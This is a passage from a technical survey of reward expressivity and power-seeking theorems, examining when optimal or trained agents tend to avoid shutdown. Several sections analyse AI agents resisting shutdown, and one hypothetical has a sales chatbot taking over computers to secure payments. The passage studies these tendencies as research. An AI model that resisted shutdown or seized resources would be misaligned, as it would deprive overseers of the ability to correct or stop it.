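Using several rewards without combining them is more flexible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies has a collection of state-based rewards that characterises it. For the lamp robot, one reward could count red lamps and the other blue, and a policy would be acceptable if both discounted totals were at least 4.

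Skalse and Abate also consider risk aversion, such as preferring a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the return. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. A reward on states therefore cannot reproduce the curved functions of the return that economists use.

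This limit disappears in a tree-shaped MDP if we count only the trajectories that are possible there, because each branch can end in its own reward. Unrolling produces such trees. Skalse and Abate reply that designing the reward would then require detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in another environment.

They call the last kind of task modal, meaning that it depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, the designer can identify and penalise the states that have no way back. But no single reward expresses a nontrivial modal task in every environment. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. This is a serious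 limit for agents that will work in environments their designers have not mapped. It also affects the many side-effect penalties that are modal.

Designers can still train agents on such tasks, and Skalse and Abate cite specialised algorithms for all three kinds. But most methods that learn a reward from human choices fit a state-based one, so they assume that such a reward can express people's preferences. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which ranks 17 ways of specifying objectives by expressive power, calls for reward learning that works with more of them.

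### Adding a finite memory

When a goal depends on the past, the agent often needs to remember only a small part of what happened. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, store that part in a reward machine, a device with finitely many memory states. At each step, the machine checks which events from a fixed list have just occurred, outputs a reward and moves to its next memory state.

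No deterministic stationary policy on the rooms can complete the earlier task of starting in room 2 and visiting room 1 and then room 3. A reward machine for this task needs three memory states: "not yet in room 1", "has been in room 1" and "finished". It gives a reward of 1 on reaching "finished". Combining the room with the memory state gives at most nine states, and a stationary policy on these succeeds by going left from room 2 before visiting room 1 and right afterwards. Reward machines can also reward partial progress. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes a version of a standard test environment in which the agent receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three subtasks in the right order.

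This adds far fewer states than unrolling. The combined MDP is finite and its states can recur, so more theorems about MDPs can apply to it, but their other premises still need checking. Theorems that require every state to be reachable from every other, such as the one about world models by Richens and colleagues, do not apply, because the robot can never go back from "has been in room 1" to "not yet in room 1".

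A reward machine is limited mainly by the size of its memory. Toro Icarte and Klassen note that reward machines have the expressive power of regular languages, the patterns that a device with finite memory can recognise. The rule "return everything you borrow" is not one of these patterns if there is no cap on how much the agent may have on loan. With a cap of 100 identical items, the machine needs 101 memory states to keep count.

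Ordinary reward machines also give fixed rewards, so they can't represent noisy ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalizes them to handle noise. *DeepDFA* (2026) separates processes in which the reward depends on the past from those in which the transitions do. Tracking the machine's memory state handles only the first kind of dependence, so the jamming hinge still needs its own counter. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) obtains a Markov environment by showing the agent a perfect copy of the memory state. An agent that can't tell whether the relevant event has occurred has no such copy, and must treat the memory state as one more hidden variable.

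### When every behaviour maximises something

Letting utility depend on the whole history in any way avoids the limits of finite memory. But every behaviour then maximises some utility function, so saying that an agent maximises utility does not rule out any behaviour.

Every deterministic policy maximises some utility function over histories. One such function is the discounted number of steps on which the agent did what the policy would have done, which is highest when the agent follows the policy at every step. A robot arm that twitches once a second and does nothing else maximises a utility function of this kind, and so does a champion chess program. It is therefore true but uninformative to say that an agent maximises expected utility over histories, because this doesn't rule out any behaviour. The next section covers what this means for power-seeking theorems.

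The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point against Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that strong optimisation removes visible violations of the expected-utility axioms, since these violations waste things the agent values. Many people concluded from this that advanced AI would pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah objected that one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility, so the description alone can't support that conclusion.

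Richard Ngo developed the objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if it cares only about which city it is in, but if it cares about whole trajectories, it may like round trips. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires utilities to be about states, and that many reasonable goals aren't. For example, an author may want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and there may be no single moment at which the state of the world shows whether this happened. A reward machine with about a thousand memory states could represent this goal if it received a signal each year indicating whether anyone had read the book. Ngo later added a note saying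 he doubted that his two definitions of coherence were useful but stood by the post's overall argument.

Critics of Shah's argument mostly accept the mathematics. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still creates a pressure towards goals, even if it doesn't guarantee them. Another reply is that developers train agents by grading results, which would eliminate an agent that spends its budget going round in circles. This seems right for many current training methods, but it is a claim about how people build AI systems and doesn't follow from the expected-utility axioms alone.

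The claim that an agent maximises utility can rule out some behaviour if we restrict what utility may depend on. A reward for each state-action pair can still make any deterministic stationary policy optimal, so requiring a state-based reward isn't enough by itself. A reward on outcomes alone is more restrictive. Suppose two corridors each lead in one step to the same library and the same workshop, and an agent chooses the library from one corridor and the workshop from the other. No reward on the two rooms makes both choices strictly best, so this behaviour would count against the claim that the agent maximises such a reward.

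Even then, someone has to decide which outcomes count as the same. Ngo notes that a traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and has new memories, so the trip never strictly returns to an earlier state. If utility may depend on such details, the agent in the corridors can prefer "library, having come from the east" to "workshop, having come from the east" and reverse that preference when it comes from the west. The claim that it maximises utility is then empty again, even though the utility depends only on states.

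## Power-seeking theorems for optimal agents

Almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, so power-seeking theorems compare how many reward functions make each action optimal. If staying on is optimal under many more reward functions than shutting down, someone who knows nothing else about an agent's reward function has some reason to expect the agent to stay on.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the first power-seeking theorems, which apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs. They were responding to a dispute between researchers who expect highly intelligent agents to gather resources and resist deactivation whatever their goals, and others who think this expectation projects human drives onto machines.

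### Measuring power

The theorems start with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and transition probabilities, which together form an MDP without a reward function. Each reward function added later assigns a number to every state.

For example, a robot at a fork can shut down or enter a kitchen. Once off, it stays off. In the kitchen, it can stay for good or move to a hall and stay there. The four states are fork, off, kitchen and hall.

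Turner and colleagues measure the power that a state gives by how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s under R, and E is the average over R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an amount per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

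Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off can only collect the reward for being off, which averages 1/2. From the kitchen it can collect the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With n places to stay, the average is n/(n + 1). Entering the kitchen therefore leads to more POWER than shutting down, so it counts as seeking power under the paper's definition.

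POWER counts every option available to an agent, including ones the agent could never find. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, although nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. In an appendix, they define a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, two final states lie to the left and three to the right, but the agent can't work out how to reach two of the three on the right. Going right therefore leads to more POWER than going left under the original definition, but less under the variant.

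### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions it averages over. If the reward is certain to be 1 for being off and 0 everywhere else, being off has the highest POWER. To avoid relying on one chosen distribution, the theorems take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. "Most" reward functions favour action a over action a′ if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these permuted versions strictly favour a as strictly favour a′. The same definition covers probability distributions over reward functions.

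The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states at the fork in 24 ways. With γ = 0.9, entering the kitchen is better in 16 of them and shutting down is better in 8.

Swapping two rewards proves that at least as many versions of the reward function favour entering the kitchen as favour shutting down. For any version under which shutting down is strictly better, we can exchange the rewards for "off" and "kitchen". Staying in the kitchen then earns what staying off used to earn, and staying off earns the smaller amount that staying in the kitchen used to earn, so entering the kitchen is now strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each version that favours shutting down has its own partner that favours the kitchen.

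"At least as many" allows a tie, so it is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most". For instance, Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. In the smallest model of this, the agent can break the vase now, later or never, and the reward depends only on whether the vase is intact. The count is then exactly even, because breaking the vase later is never strictly better than both of the other choices, and so the extra option adds nothing to the count in favor of waiting.

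### The theorems

Proposition 6.9 generalises the swap, using the visit counts of every policy available after each action. Suppose that exchanging some states in pairs turns all the visit counts available after a′ into visit counts available after a. The proposition then draws two conclusions:

- For most reward functions, a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, provided that a′ never leads back to the starting state.
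- For most reward functions, a is at least as likely to be optimal, provided that the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking one of the two (or an equivalent action) at the starting state.

If a also offers something extra that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claims are false, so a general tie is impossible.

The match has to be exact at every step. For example, add a corridor between the fork and the kitchen, and give every state a reward of 1 except one, which gets 0. There are five versions, one for each state that could get the 0. With γ = 0.9, shutting down is strictly better in two of them (when the corridor or the kitchen gets the 0) and carrying on is strictly better in one (when the off state gets the 0), so one extra step reverses the count for this reward function.

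Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries in Proposition 6.9 are hard to satisfy. Their main result, Theorem 6.13, uses the long-run average reward instead, so a corridor no longer matters. In the long run, a policy settles into a pattern, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle. The fraction of time spent in each state describes this pattern. Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns that the agent can reach. Suppose that exchanging states in pairs turns D′ into part of D, and that no pattern outside both sets shares a state with either set if it is uniquely best for some reward function. Then for most reward functions, the best pattern is at least as likely to lie in D as in D′.

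Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than the first. If there is also a third, it is false that most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the first. The agent may still pass through the first state, as a robot may pause in the middle of a room and then move on. But a robot can't move on from shutdown, so one that ends up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether. The paper's example is Pac-Man with the usual rules but no fixed score. Being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run patterns possible, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost.

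However, an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. The paper describes an environment with uniformly random rewards in which one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER averages how much an agent can get, while optimality probability measures how often an action is best. The two measures agree when the agent chooses between actions that each lead to a separate set of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other.

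| Part of the assumption | Where the proofs use it |
|---|---|
| Finite states | A reward function has finitely many permuted versions, which can then be counted |
| State seen by the agent | The available visit counts include those of policies that act differently in every state |
| State-based reward | Value is visit counts times rewards, so exchanging two states has the same effect as exchanging their rewards |
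| Recurrence | Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 compare long-run patterns; Proposition 6.9 does not need them |
| Symmetry | One set of options has to contain an exact copy of another |

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs, that most real tasks are partially observable, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the key conclusions to generalise, but caution that the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also point out that counting every permuted version of a reward function equally ignores the fact that designers try to choose good ones.

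### From states to histories

Turner (2021), in *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, argues that the theorems don't depend on the MDP assumption. They need a finite list of outcomes, a utility for each outcome and an agent that maximises expected utility. Each policy gives every outcome a probability, and the policy's value is the sum of probability times utility over all outcomes. This has the same form as visit counts times rewards, so the swap works as before. The outcomes can be whole histories of observations rather than states, and the agent need not see the full state of the world.

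The post also uses a stronger counting rule. If one set of options contains n separate copies of another, then the larger set is at least as good as the smaller one under at least n/(n + 1) of the permuted versions of any utility function.

Suppose a robot chooses whether to shut down or carry on. If it carries on, it sets a lamp to red or blue three times and sees the colour each time. If it shuts down, it sees darkness three times. Each possible outcome has an independent random utility drawn from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is therefore equally likely to be the best, and an optimal robot chooses the branch that contains the best one.

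| What utility depends on | Outcomes after shutting down | Outcomes after carrying on | Share of objectives that favour carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last observation | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The observation history | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The action-observation history | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

The first row is the MDP case, with long-run average reward and a lamp that keeps its last colour forever. Histories that end in the same colour must then have the same value, so carrying on has only two distinct outcomes that could be best. With twenty choices instead of three, the share in the first row would still be 2/3, but the share in the second would be 1,048,576 out of 1,048,577. Turner concludes that a randomly chosen utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than a randomly chosen reward function.

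In the third row the tendency disappears. After shutdown, the robot sees only darkness whichever of its two buttons it presses. But the action-observation history still records the presses, so three presses produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different histories. A utility function may rank one of these, such as "off, then left, left, right", above everything else. Swapping each history after shutdown with the history after carrying on that has the same presses shows that exactly as many versions of the utility function favour one branch as the other. Turner says optimal behaviour for such utilities will tend to look like "random twitching".

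The count depends on how many outcomes the utility function distinguishes, which need not have anything to do with control over the world. If the robot had three dead buttons after shutdown and two working ones otherwise, there would be 27 histories with shutdown and 8 without, and 27/35 of random objectives would favour shutting down. If the log stopped at shutdown, there would be only one history with shutdown, and the share of objectives that favour carrying on would go back to 8/9.

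Rewards for single state-action pairs don't have this effect. If the agent has m useless actions in each of the three final states, there are m rewards to choose from after shutdown and 2m after carrying on, so the share is still 2/3. The tendency disappears only when the objective can depend on the whole sequence of useless actions.

Turner's example has four black-and-white pixels. The agent flips one pixel at each step, but flipping the first pixel on the first move "kills" the agent, and its later actions change nothing. For rewards on final images, the post counts 16 images that a surviving agent can reach, which would mean that 16/17 of reward functions favour survival. That count is too high, because each flip switches the number of white pixels between odd and even, so only 8 of the 16 images are possible at any given time. The share is therefore at most 8/9. Most reward functions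 still favour survival, and the contrast with observation histories, which are far more numerous than final images, still holds.

A comment on the post describes a chess experiment by Beal and Smith that provides some evidence from outside the theory. Chess programs look several moves ahead and use an evaluation function to score the positions they reach. Beal and Smith used random scores instead, and versions of the program that searched more deeply still consistently beat versions that searched less. The deeper searchers made moves that left them with more legal moves later. This fits the counting argument well, since a branch with more final positions is more likely to contain the one with the most extreme random score. It also shows that a program can favour keeping its options open without having a goal that involves them, although these programs searched explicitly and their scores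 were actually random.

### Randomness and hidden states

When each sequence of actions leads to only one sequence of observations, the required copies are easy to find, because every lottery puts probability 1 on a single history and any history can be swapped with any other. Turner mostly sets aside random environments, noting that whether the theorems apply depends on the details of the randomness. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness makes the symmetries required by Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy.

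A small amount of randomness can make Theorem 6.13 inapplicable, even if the agent sees everything. Suppose the robot at the fork can shut down or enter a lobby with two doors, one to the kitchen and one to the hall. Each door locks behind it, and one time in ten the robot goes through the wrong one. Shutting down leads to one state for certain, whereas entering the lobby leads only to 90:10 gambles between the two rooms. Exchanging states cannot turn a certain outcome into a gamble, so the theorem does not apply.

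The conclusion can fail too. Suppose the robot maximizes long-run average reward and, as before, every state has a reward of 1 except one, which has 0. If the 0 is for the kitchen or the hall, the robot can get at most 0.9 by carrying on, so shutting down is better. Carrying on is strictly better only if the 0 is for being off. Shutting down is therefore better in two of the three versions, and this would still be true if the robot stumbled one time in a thousand.

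Slight randomness breaks the claim about every reward function, but it barely changes the share of randomly drawn reward functions for which carrying on is better than shutting down. If the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, carrying on is worth 0.9 times the larger of two rewards plus 0.1 times the smaller. It beats shutting down with probability 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 63%, compared with 67% if the robot never stumbled.

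Hidden states can weaken the result more. Suppose the robot never stumbles, but the two doors look identical and a coin toss decides which leads where. The theorem would apply if the robot could see the arrangement, because it could then choose its room. Without that information, carrying on gives it an even chance of either room, whichever door it picks. The share of uniformly random reward functions that favour carrying on falls to exactly 1/2. For a particular reward function, we can count how many of the ways to assign its rewards to the three states favour each choice. If one state has a reward of 0 and the others have 1, shutting down is better in two of the three versions, whereas if one state has 1 and the others have 0, carrying on is better in two of the three.

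A check for symmetry that uses the full MDP gives the wrong answer for an agent that can't see the state. The correct check uses the lotteries the agent can bring about. The theorem about lotteries is still true, but its premise may rarely hold in a random environment with hidden states. Nobody has shown how often it holds in realistic environments.

Limited observation can also make the tendency stronger. In a world with reversible physics, every sequence of actions leaves the world in a different state. An agent that sees the full state therefore observes a record of its own past actions, even useless ones, as in the third row of the lamp table. Turner notes that this no longer follows if the agent sees only part of the world. For example, each press of a dead button might leave a scratch somewhere. A robot that sees the scratches can observe eight different outcomes after shutdown, but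 a robot that doesn't see them can observe only one, so the tendency to carry on returns.

Turner says that some key results break when there are infinitely many outcomes, but suggests that finite sets may be enough because a finite mind can only consider finitely many outcomes. There can be a continuum of belief states, so this argument is a reason to approximate them with a finite set, but it doesn't prove the results for the continuum.

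### Does the count depend on how we draw the model?

The lamp example suggests an objection that a commenter with the username ofer raised against the original theorems. Suppose a student writes about every action in a blog that no one reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and the MDP unrolls into a tree with the same number of branches at every point. With independent, identically distributed rewards, all states then have equal POWER. (In a finite tree this holds only for states at the same depth, but those are the states that matter when comparing two actions.) Whether the agent seeks power therefore seems to depend on the modeller's arbitrary choice to include the blog in the state.

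Turner (2021), in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, replies that the choice of MDP isn't arbitrary. Engineers decide what an agent receives as input and what it can output, and those decisions, together with how the world responds, determine the MDP. For example, most reward functions would favour dying immediately in Pac-Man if the "game over" screen were 5 googolplex different states. Whether it is depends on how the agent encodes the screen, which we can check, and Pac-Man agents don't encode it that way.

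Another commenter answered that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the interface. One could give Pac-Man a single "lives happily ever after" state that covers everything after escaping the ghost. Escaping would then lead to one final state, just as dying does, and would not count as seeking power. Turner agreed that there may be several reasonable encodings. The theory's predictions apply to the agent under whichever encoding the engineers use.

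This seems right about the model, but it leaves open which reward functions to count. Ofer's next example was a sales chatbot. Its state is all the text so far, including messages sent after the customer has closed the browser. Both sides agreed that POWER is then the same in every state. Ofer argued that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still take over computers to secure its payments. Turner replied that this concerns one particular reward function, while the theorems concern most reward functions. Ofer didn't see why results about most reward functions mattered if the ones we are likely to encounter are simple.

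Turner also expects the goals that people give to AI systems to be much more structured than random utilities over histories, so some tendency to seek power may still survive in practice where the count is even. That is plausible, but it isn't a theorem. In the comments on the post about histories, one participant argued that the results would look similar if simpler utility functions were given more weight, but later marked the argument as wrong. Specifying a permutation takes extra information, so the permuted version of a simple function may be much more complex and therefore get less weight.

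The dispute matters in practice for agents built on language models. If we model such an agent as an MDP whose state is everything in its context, the state includes a log of its actions. Whether the tree of possible histories branches as much after shutdown as it does without shutdown then depends on how people stop the agent. If they end the process, the log ends too, so only one history follows shutdown. If they revoke its permissions but leave it running, it can keep issuing commands, and the log records each refusal. Random objectives over such logs would favour avoiding the first kind of shutdown but not the second. This offers little reassurance about the second kind, because an objective such as "get the tests to pass" doesn't depend on which commands were refused. Under that objective, losing its permissions leaves the agent with a single outcome, in which the tests still fail.

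| Restated version | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Finite sets of lotteries over any outcomes | Carries over |
| Deterministic observations, utility over observation histories | Carries over, with a larger share |
| Deterministic observations, utility over action-observation histories, with actions logged after shutdown | True but uninformative |
| Hidden states, symmetry checked on the full MDP | False without the assumption |
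| Hidden states, symmetry checked on the lotteries available to the agent | Carries over, though the premise may seldom hold |
| Partial view for the human only | Carries over |

The verdict in the third row follows from each branch containing a copy of the other. The theorem therefore applies in both directions and shows only that equal numbers of versions favour carrying on and shutting down, so neither option has a majority.

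### Turner's later view

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the post about histories, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". An almost identical note appears at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the companion post on the original theorems. Turner now thinks the posts treat a reward function as if it were the agent's goal. In practice, training usually uses reward as a signal for updating the network, and the resulting network need not be optimal or pursue reward at all.

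The note doesn't withdraw any of the mathematics. It objects to the theorems' focus on optimal agents, which would remain even if the theorems dealt perfectly with hidden states and histories. One defense of that focus is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, so if a design is dangerous at the optimum, its designers need a reason to think training will stop short of it. But the standard convergence proofs assume a finite MDP in which the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly, which can't happen if the states are histories.

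Turner and Tadepalli drop the optimality requirement and instead ask whether changing a parameter of a decision procedure can redirect it towards different outcomes.

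## Power-seeking theorems for trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem about retargetable decision procedures, whether or not they are optimal. A procedure is retargetable if changing its settings would change its behaviour in the way the theorem requires.

### Retargetability

A decision procedure, in this sense, takes a parameter and returns a probability for each set of outcomes. The parameter can be a reward function, and the procedure can be a whole training run followed by whatever the trained agent does. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n permutations of the parameter's entries that meet these conditions for every parameter that favours A:

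- Each permutation produces a parameter that favours B.
- The permuted parameter is still one of those under consideration.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

By Theorem 3.6, at least n times as many permuted versions of any parameter favour B as favour A. The proof starts with the group of all versions that favour A. Each of the n permutations turns this group into an equally large group of versions that favour B, because a permutation never merges two different parameters. The last condition keeps the n new groups from overlapping.

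For example, suppose Pac-Man can run into a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and the ghost gets the 10 in two of them. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns those two assignments into the other four. Here n is 2, so an agent that picks the best outcome avoids the ghost in at least two thirds of the cases. The procedure doesn't have to optimise anything. In another of the paper's examples, it takes a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1, which makes it 5-retargetable.

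This proof doesn't use states, transitions or observations, so the theorem itself doesn't depend on the MDP assumption. The hard part is showing that a given training process meets the three conditions.

Turner and Tadepalli try this for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player can leave the first room to collect items such as keys and swords. They first consider an agent that maximises a reward based on the screen it sees at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, and n is the ratio of the two numbers, rounded down. Most of these reward functions therefore lead the agent to leave. The analysis already allows for partial observability, because the reward depends on the screen rather than on the full state of the game, but it relies on the game being deterministic. Turner and Tadepalli expect a random version to work similarly, but that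 needs a separate check, because a small chance of slipping can destroy the required symmetry, as in the example of the robot with the unreliable doors.

Turner and Tadepalli then consider agents that learn, where the reward is the sum of fixed weights for the items held at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room under any weights, so permuting the weights can't redirect it. A better explorer might stay for the key when the key is worth more than the sword, and leave for the sword when the weights are swapped. Because this swap is a single permutation, the theorem guarantees only that at least as many weightings lead the agent to leave as to stay. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable.

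The prediction also depends on which parameter we permute. Suppose the player dies unless the first move is down the ladder. A simple learner chooses among five moves and is rewarded only for its first move. It is 4-retargetable away from "down", so most of its reward settings lead to death. If the reward instead depends on where the player ends up, most reward functions favour going down and surviving.

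Although Theorem 3.6 doesn't assume a finite environment, Turner and Tadepalli say they don't see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states. One obstacle is that if a reward function has infinitely many entries, infinitely many of its permuted versions may favour each side, which makes "n times as many" meaningless. The item weights avoid this problem because four weights can be permuted in only 24 ways, however large the game is. Using the theorem on a real system would require finding a similarly short parameter vector and showing that permuting it changes what the trained agent does. For a language model, a direct test would require a separate training run for each permutation.

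### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply Theorem 3.6 to the goals an agent might have learned. They assume that training gives the agent a reward function drawn at random from all those under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level may have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

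The theorem concerns an agent that is in a state it never visited during training and can either shut down, which leads to a final state, or do something else. Let V(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to a state s under a policy that goes there and keeps returning. For a robot that reaches a room at step T and stays there, V is γ^(T−1) ÷ (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, V is above 1 for any room the robot can reach within 22 steps.

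If shutting down is optimal under some goal and V(s) is above 1, shutdown must have a higher reward than s, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but collects the reward for s a total of V(s) times. After the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is no longer optimal, because the agent can collect the higher reward V(s) times by staying on. For example, suppose γ = 0.9, shutdown has a reward of 5, and a kitchen the robot can enter immediately has a reward of 0.4. Shutdown is then worth 5 and the kitchen 4. After the swap, the kitchen is worth 50 and shutdown 0.4. If n reachable recurrent states have V above 1, there are n such swaps, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals with a strict preference favour avoiding shutdown.

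| Step of the proof | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Some policy reaches s and keeps returning | Recurrence, and an agent that can tell where it is |
| V(s) rises above 1 as γ approaches 1 | Recurrence |
| A state's reward counts once per visit | State-based, non-negative rewards |
| Shutdown pays only once | A final state where the run ends |
| The swapped goal still fits the training data | No route from the training states to the new ones |
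| n/(n + 1) of goals avoid shutdown | Finite states, and a goal drawn uniformly |

The fourth step differs from the earlier power-seeking theorems, in which an agent that is shut down keeps collecting the shutdown state's reward forever. Under that convention, no state can receive more visits than the shutdown state, so this proof would give n = 0.

The fifth step has a gap. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't return from the new state to any training state, but the proof also needs the reverse. Suppose a robot spent its training in a workshop and never used a one-way hatch to a corridor, where it could shut down or enter a kitchen and stay. Let γ = 0.99, and let the goal give 1 per step in the workshop, 50 for shutting down and 0 for the corridor and kitchen. Staying in the workshop is worth 100 and leaving about 50, so the goal fits the robot's behaviour. After the swap, the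 kitchen gives 50 per step and leaving is worth about 4,900, so the goal no longer fits. Among the assignments of these four rewards that fit the behaviour, two favour shutting down in the corridor and one favours the kitchen. The theorem implies that at least as many should favour the kitchen. Assuming that no action available in training leads to the new states closes the gap.

Hidden states weaken the theorem less. The proof only needs a policy that visits s more than once on average, after discounting, and an agent can sometimes do this without seeing where it is, as in the random walk Cifuentes used. Suppose that at each step a robot can stay in its room or go through a door to one of 20 rooms at random. A robot that sees the rooms can search for the right one and stay there, so V is above 1 once γ exceeds about 0.8. A robot that can't tell the rooms apart spends a twentieth of its time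 in each on average, so γ must exceed 0.95. With γ = 0.9, the theorem guarantees that at least 20/21 of goals favour staying on for the first robot, but it guarantees nothing for the second. This version of the theorem therefore still holds with hidden states, though with a different bound, provided the agent can't fall into a trap it doesn't see.

### When every context is new

If a language agent's state is its whole context, no state ever recurs, as in any unrolled process. The agent visits each state at most once, so V is at most 1, n is 0, and the bound implies nothing about whether the agent would avoid shutdown. Some systems drop the oldest text when the context is full. A context could then recur in principle, but only if the later text, including tool output, repeated it exactly.

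Krakovna and Kramar state at the start that the environment is a finite MDP, and Theorem 2 requires a high enough discount factor for at least one reachable recurrent state. Their closing list of assumptions for future work to relax includes a finite state space and a high discount factor but not recurrence. Readers might therefore think the theorem covers a language agent with a bounded number of steps and a high discount factor.

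A natural repair is to swap the values of whole histories instead of the rewards of states. Suppose outcomes are deterministic, shutdown leads to one complete history, and carrying on can lead to N others. If the shutdown history has the highest value, swapping its value with that of any other history makes carrying on optimal. The N swaps never produce the same goal, so Theorem 3.6 applies with n = N. For the robot that sets a lamp three times, at least 8/9 of goals favour carrying on. The argument needs neither recurrence nor discounting. It also avoids the problem with the hatch if the new situation starts from a new prompt, because no training history can then lead to it.

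However, the repair depends on the assumption that training leaves the values of new histories completely open. Suppose developers train an agent to accept shutdown in a million different conversations, and the next conversation contains one new word. Every continuation from that word is a new history, so the values of these continuations can be swapped freely, and the bound is the same as it would have been without the training. Under this assumption, the agent has learned nothing general about shutdown.

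Neural networks usually generalise from features that many histories share. A coding agent might learn one weight for passing tests and another for following instructions. Swapping the values of two individual histories would produce a goal that the network couldn't represent with these weights, which violates the second condition of retargetability. We could swap the weights instead, but then n is at most 1 for this swap, and the new goal must still fit the agent's behaviour in training. If training included cases where the agent had to give up on a test to follow an instruction, the swapped weights would often predict the wrong choice in those cases. Such cases can rule out the goals that the power-seeking argument relies on, whereas no amount of training data can rule them out under the repair with whole histories.

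| Restated version of Krakovna and Kramar's theorem | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, state-based reward, no traps | Carries over with a changed bound |
| Histories as states | True but uninformative |
| Deterministic outcomes, values of whole histories swapped freely, one history after shutdown | Carries over, with n equal to the number of histories without shutdown |
| Goals built from a few learned features | Not known |
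| Partial view for the human only | Carries over |

These verdicts take into account the extra assumption about routes out of training. The verdict in the last row holds because the set of possible goals depends on how the agent behaved in training, regardless of what the person rewarding it could see.

### Objections to the theorems

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds the existing theorems limited because they assume that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards for single steps, and because they make strong assumptions about the situations agents face. To avoid the first assumption, Tarsney replaces the MDP framework's state-based reward with a finite decision tree that has a utility for each final outcome. Tarsney represents an agent's unknown goals with a random utility function, whose distribution treats all outcomes alike and rules out no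 range of utilities.

In this setting, one agent has more power than another if it can bring about every lottery the other can, and some that the other can't. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power. With some idealisation, staying on usually gives an agent more power than being shut off, because an agent that stays on can do nothing and get the same result as if it were off.

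Hidden states cause no special difficulty here, since the tree can branch on the agent's observations. But the survival example depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are complete logs of actions and observations, an agent that stays on and does nothing produces a different log from one that is off. The larger set then contains at best a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and Tarsney proves only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, unless the copy lies strictly inside it.

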